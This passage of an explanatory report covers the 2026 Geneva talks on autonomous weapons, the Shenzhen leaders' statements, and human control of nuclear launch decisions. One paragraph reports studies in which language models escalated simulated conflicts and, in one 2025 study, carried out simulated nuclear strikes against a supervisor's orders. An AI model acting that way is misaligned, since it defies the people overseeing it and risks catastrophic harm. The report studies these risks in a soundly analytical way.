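The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in Geneva from 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. A group of 50 states, led by Ireland, wanted a fixed timetable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), citing a report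 in The Guardian, experts would have negotiated for 25 days in 2027 and delivered a draft protocol that year.

Under the convention's consensus rule, any of its 128 members can block a decision. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats had doubted since September that the United States and Russia would accept international rules. The United States largely held that each state should impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own weapons in Ukraine.

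The fullest account of the final night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty. Supporters of a treaty first gave up their demand for a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still told states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

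Løvold blames both powers, but diplomats who spoke to The Guardian distinguished between them. They said Russia deliberately delayed the talks while the American delegation looked for a statement that everyone could accept, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The article also reports that the United States proposed spending five years agreeing on a mandate, and that in September the two delegations had removed from an earlier draft a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

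The positions of several other governments are less clear. РБК-Україна lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement, while Bot Mutiny counts France and Germany among the 50 countries that wanted a strict negotiating mandate. France and Germany may have supported negotiations without promising to accept a binding result. Estimates of how many countries wanted binding rules vary from more than 95 to more than 100.

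The mandate gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they must recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under existing law and which they can only regulate, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate does not require states to stop fielding any weapon in the meantime, and the experts must again decide by consensus.

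The objectors are right that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons and forbids indiscriminate attacks. But each state interprets that law for its own weapons, usually in secret reviews. A better argument against a treaty is that software is hard to check, so a rival could break the rules undetected and they may bind only honest states. Supporters can reply that the United States still thinks the biological weapons treaty is worth keeping, although the Soviet Union broke it.

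States can also negotiate outside the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insisted that a binding agreement was still possible, and campaigners have named the UN General Assembly as an alternative forum. The Ottawa treaty began this way. After the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate outside it, and they finished within about a year. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could have clear rules and many members, but it would probably lack the states with the most advanced weapons. Their neighbours might then leave in a crisis, as Russia's neighbours left the Ottawa treaty.

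### Human control of nuclear launch

Rivals have found it easier to agree that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. The following month Biden signed a defence act declaring it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying funds for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

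In the two-state game, an accidental nuclear launch would do enormous harm, and automating launch offers little gain. A state with missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate even after a surprise attack, so it does not need a machine to fire within seconds. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. An automatic system set to launch on such a warning would have fired.

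A promise about the final decision does not cover the information that leads to it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon plan to connect nuclear command and communications to a wider network in which AI helps sort information for commanders. A president with a few minutes to respond could depend on a summary from this network as much as the Patriot crew depended on a symbol.

Language models would be a particularly risky source of advice. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which all five models tested tended to escalate simulated conflicts, some of them suddenly. In a 2025 study of 12 models, simulated nuclear strikes occurred even against a supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced those models, and a simulation can't show what officers would do with the advice. But the results justify keeping language models out of nuclear warning and planning until someone has tested newer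 ones in that role.

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Geneva talks. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks. China did not continue its earlier talks with the United States after 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, and the United States broke off its talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

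Trump and Xi also reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen about military AI. Describing it on television, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

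Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's first version would rule out automatic mode at the air base, while his second might allow almost any autonomous weapon. If a president ordered an air campaign and software then chose a thousand targets without anyone checking them, a person would still have started the operation.
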